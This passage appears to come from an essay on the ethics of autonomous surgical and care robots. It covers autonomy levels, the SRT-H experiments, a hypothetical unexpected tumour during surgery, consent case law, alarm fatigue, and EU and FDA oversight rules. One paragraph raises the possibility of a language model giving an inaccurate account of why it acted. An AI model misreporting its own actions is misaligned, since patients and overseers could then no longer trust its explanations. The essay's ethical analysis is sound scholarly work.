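| 1: robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement, for example by keeping a tool out of a forbidden area | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, starts it and watches |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes ways to do a task and carries one out | Selects or approves the plan |
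| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Robots in ordinary use are at the low levels, near the top of the table. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, used levels 0 to 2 as a rough sign that a publication was about existing machines. They found the levels hard to apply because many authors said little about what their robot could do. Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared since 2015. They put 86 per cent at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3, with none higher.

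This had not changed much by September 2026. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the newest da Vinci system had just received European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments are pressing. This feature improves the surgeon's control without making the robot more autonomous.

Researchers have gone further in the laboratory, where Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 on SRT-H, a system that operates da Vinci instruments by itself. One part of its software chooses the next step and describes it in words, and another turns those words and the camera images into movements. The Robot Report explains that the system learned from captioned videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from dead pigs. It then had to perform 17 tasks in a row, including finding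 the right duct and artery, clipping them and cutting them with scissors. Periop Leader (2025) adds that it was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, operated on a pig in 2022, but it needed highly controlled conditions and marked tissue.

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but accounts of what it did differ. Krieger called the operation "really a full procedure" in a quotation reprinted by ZME Science, which also wrote that no human had intervened. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) describes "a portion" of a gallbladder operation, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "routine help from humans". The more modest descriptions fit the robot's tasks better, since clipping and cutting are only part of removing a gallbladder.

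Eight successes are also too few to show that the robot is reliable. If it failed in one operation out of ten, it would still complete eight in a row 43 per cent of the time. With a failure rate of 31 per cent, it would still do so about 5 per cent of the time. The robot operated on organs with no blood flowing through them, and there was no patient whose wishes could complicate the task.

Newer experiments have mostly kept a surgeon in charge. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reports that surgeons in San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals. The surgeons controlled the robots remotely throughout, although the robots look more independent than a da Vinci. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots on an assistant's job, following the surgeon's thread during stitching.

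### A tumour that nobody expected

Suppose a future robot at level 4 is removing a woman's gallbladder because of painful stones. A surgeon in a room down the corridor is supervising it and two other robots. The camera shows a pale, hard lump on her liver. She agreed to have her gallbladder removed, but nobody asked her about her liver, and she is now under anaesthetic.

| Option | Reason for it | Reason against it |
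|---|---|---|
| Remove the lump | It may be cancer, and she might avoid a second operation | She has not agreed, the liver can bleed heavily, and the lump may be harmless |
| Take a small sample | Doctors would learn what it is | She has not agreed to this either, and it carries some risk |
| Finish the planned operation and report the lump | She can decide later, awake and with better information | A tumour might need attention before the robot goes on |
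| Pause and call the surgeon | A person with the authority to change the plan can look | She spends longer under anaesthetic, and two other patients lose their supervisor |

Two Canadian court cases show when human surgeons have been allowed to go beyond what a patient consented to. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it without consent. The court accepted this because he acted to protect the patient's life and health, and waiting would have been unreasonable. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found fibroid tumours in the womb and tied the woman's tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. He lost because the procedure was not urgent, only convenient to do during the caesarean.

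The lump on the liver is closer to the second case. Unless it is bleeding or threatens her in some other way, the robot should leave it alone, record what it saw and make sure somebody tells her. It should also call the surgeon, who may want a closer look while the camera is inside.

Now suppose the lump is in the wall of the gallbladder itself. Her consent covers removing the gallbladder, so a robot that only checked the form would carry on. But if the lump is cancer, an ordinary removal could tear the wall and spill cancer cells into her abdomen. She may need a different operation by a specialist, so the robot should stop before it cuts. Carrying on is more dangerous even though the form permits it, and the robot could recognize this only if it understood what the operation was for.

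A goal-directed view of surgery doesn't settle either version. The goal of restoring her health might even favour removing the lump from her liver at once, since it leaves out her right to decide. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe could answer that a finer description would separate the clipping and cutting, which a robot may do, from changing the plan, which a person must do. That division is right, and the surgeon could also ask the woman beforehand what she would want if the operation revealed something unexpected. But the robot would still have to detect when its part had ended.

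### How does the robot know when to stop?

In his chapter of the collection by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Mark Waser argues that a medical machine needs ways to recognise situations that are beyond its expertise and require a human specialist. In the woman's operation, the robot would have to recognise four things:

1. Something is there that it didn't expect. A system that has learned only from healthy organs might classify the lump as ordinary liver and be quite sure of it.
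2. The lump could matter. Old scars, cysts and odd deposits of fat also look unusual.
3. Dealing with it would go beyond what she agreed to, or would change the risks of what she agreed to.
4. It can stop safely. If it has half closed a clip on an artery, it should finish the clip first.

The third is a moral skill, though a much smaller one than deciding what to do about the lump. Engineers could try to avoid the need for it by making the robot stop for anything unfamiliar. The robot would then not need to understand consent, but it would stop very often because human bodies vary.

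Suppose that p is the robot's estimate of the chance that a lump is a tumour, M is the harm of missing one and F is the harm of a needless interruption. The robot should call the surgeon when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as interrupting the surgeon for nothing, the robot should call the surgeon whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 per cent. As with the pain alarms, a person has to decide in advance how much worse one error is than the other.

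The formula also treats every call as equally useful, but surgeons pay less attention to an alarm that is nearly always false. The next table uses invented figures for 10,000 operations, where 50 of the patients have an unexpected tumour.

| How readily the robot calls | Tumours it flags | False alarms | Share of calls the surgeon checks properly | Tumours the surgeon finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
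| Rarely | 30 | 50 | 98% | 29 |
| Sometimes | 44 | 500 | 90% | 40 |
| Often | 49 | 3,000 | 60% | 29 |

With these figures, the most sensitive robot interrupts three operations in ten but helps the surgeon find no more tumours than the least sensitive one. The loss of attention in this example is invented, but the problem is well known in hospitals. Sendelbach and Funk reported in *Alarm Fatigue* (2013) that between 72 and 99 per cent of clinical alarms were false.

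If the robot rarely calls the surgeon, it will miss some tumours, and she will be less prepared to take over when it does call. A surgeon called in after three quiet weeks hasn't seen how the tissue behaved over the past hour. She has to work out where the robot is, what it has already cut and why it stopped, perhaps while the patient is bleeding. Formosa and Ryan accept that people who hand moral work to machines may get worse at it, and they urge particular caution in care. A surgeon's operating skills could fade in the same way. She should therefore keep operating regularly, and the robot should send her the images and a short account of the situation when it calls.

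### Can a care robot answer for what it did?

If the robot cuts into the tumour, the woman will want to know why. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026), an ethicist at the University of Graz, distinguishes answerability from accountability. An agent is answerable if people can rightly ask it for an explanation, whereas accountability requires someone to accept blame and its consequences. Kropf argues that care robots can be answerable without being accountable.

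In his example, a robot called NAO leads a discussion in a nursing home and reveals something personal about Tom, one of the residents. Tom can demand an explanation because the robot's action affected his interests. He can do so even though NAO didn't mean to expose him, since people also owe explanations for accidents. NAO's reasons are the priorities and learned patterns that led it to choose one action over another, and it can report these even if it has never reflected on them.

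Kropf argues that a good explanation must be sincere and refer to acceptable moral standards. He thinks a robot can meet the second requirement because people have built standards into it. It can be sincere only in the minimal sense that its answer reliably reflects the process that led to its action, so NAO is not expressing remorse if it says "I'm sorry, Tom".

Even minimal sincerity is harder to achieve than he suggests. He rules out conscious deception, but a robot can give a false explanation without intending to deceive. A language model might give a considerate explanation for mentioning Tom's secret, when it actually did so because the software had stored the secret in the wrong file. A record of what the robot detected and did would be better evidence than its explanation, though Tom would probably need a person to explain the record.

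Kropf doesn't want people to direct every question to the designers, because that would ignore what the robot contributed. This is reasonable as long as people don't stop at the robot's answer. NAO can report that it used the story because Tom had told it in an earlier session, but it can't answer for the decision to let it store private conversations or to leave it in charge of the group. An apology from the robot could help the nursing home avoid questions about those decisions.

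Formosa and Ryan see the remaining gap as a practical problem that regulation can close. A dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every movement, and the law could treat a robot's owner or manufacturer similarly. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already does this to some extent. It expressly counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

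### What the law requires

The EU has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The safe state matters in surgery and lifting, where a robot can't always stop safely halfway. The Act counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval, as surgical robots do.

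These duties do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, and The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that it postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. That date may still change for medical devices, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate their AI mainly through medical device law.

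A companion robot that is not a medical device could still be high-risk if it infers emotions from a person's face or voice, and the earlier date would then apply. The Act's preamble does not count pain as an emotion, so this rule could cover a robot that recognises sadness but not one that recognises only pain.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to remove risks through safe design as far as possible, and to use protective measures such as alarms for the risks that remain. A company therefore can't simply build a robot that misses tumours and rely on a surgeon to catch them.

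The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 for medical devices. The FDA judges each device by its intended use, so clearing a robot for use under a surgeon's control does not clear it to operate alone. Most surgical robots reach the market because they are similar enough to an earlier device. A robot that made its own medical decisions would have no such predecessor and would probably face a more demanding review. In 2021, the FDA and regulators in Canada and Britain published principles that recommend assessing how well the person and the AI perform together. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers to describe how much of the usual work their device automates. Since 2 February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated an international standard that requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's production.

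None of these rules limits how many robots one surgeon may supervise or sets how quickly a nurse must answer a call. Under the AI Act, a hospital will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A daughter who buys a robot for her mother will have no such duty, because the Act exempts people who use AI for private purposes. The manufacturer must still design a high-risk robot so that someone can oversee it, but at night that person may be asleep.
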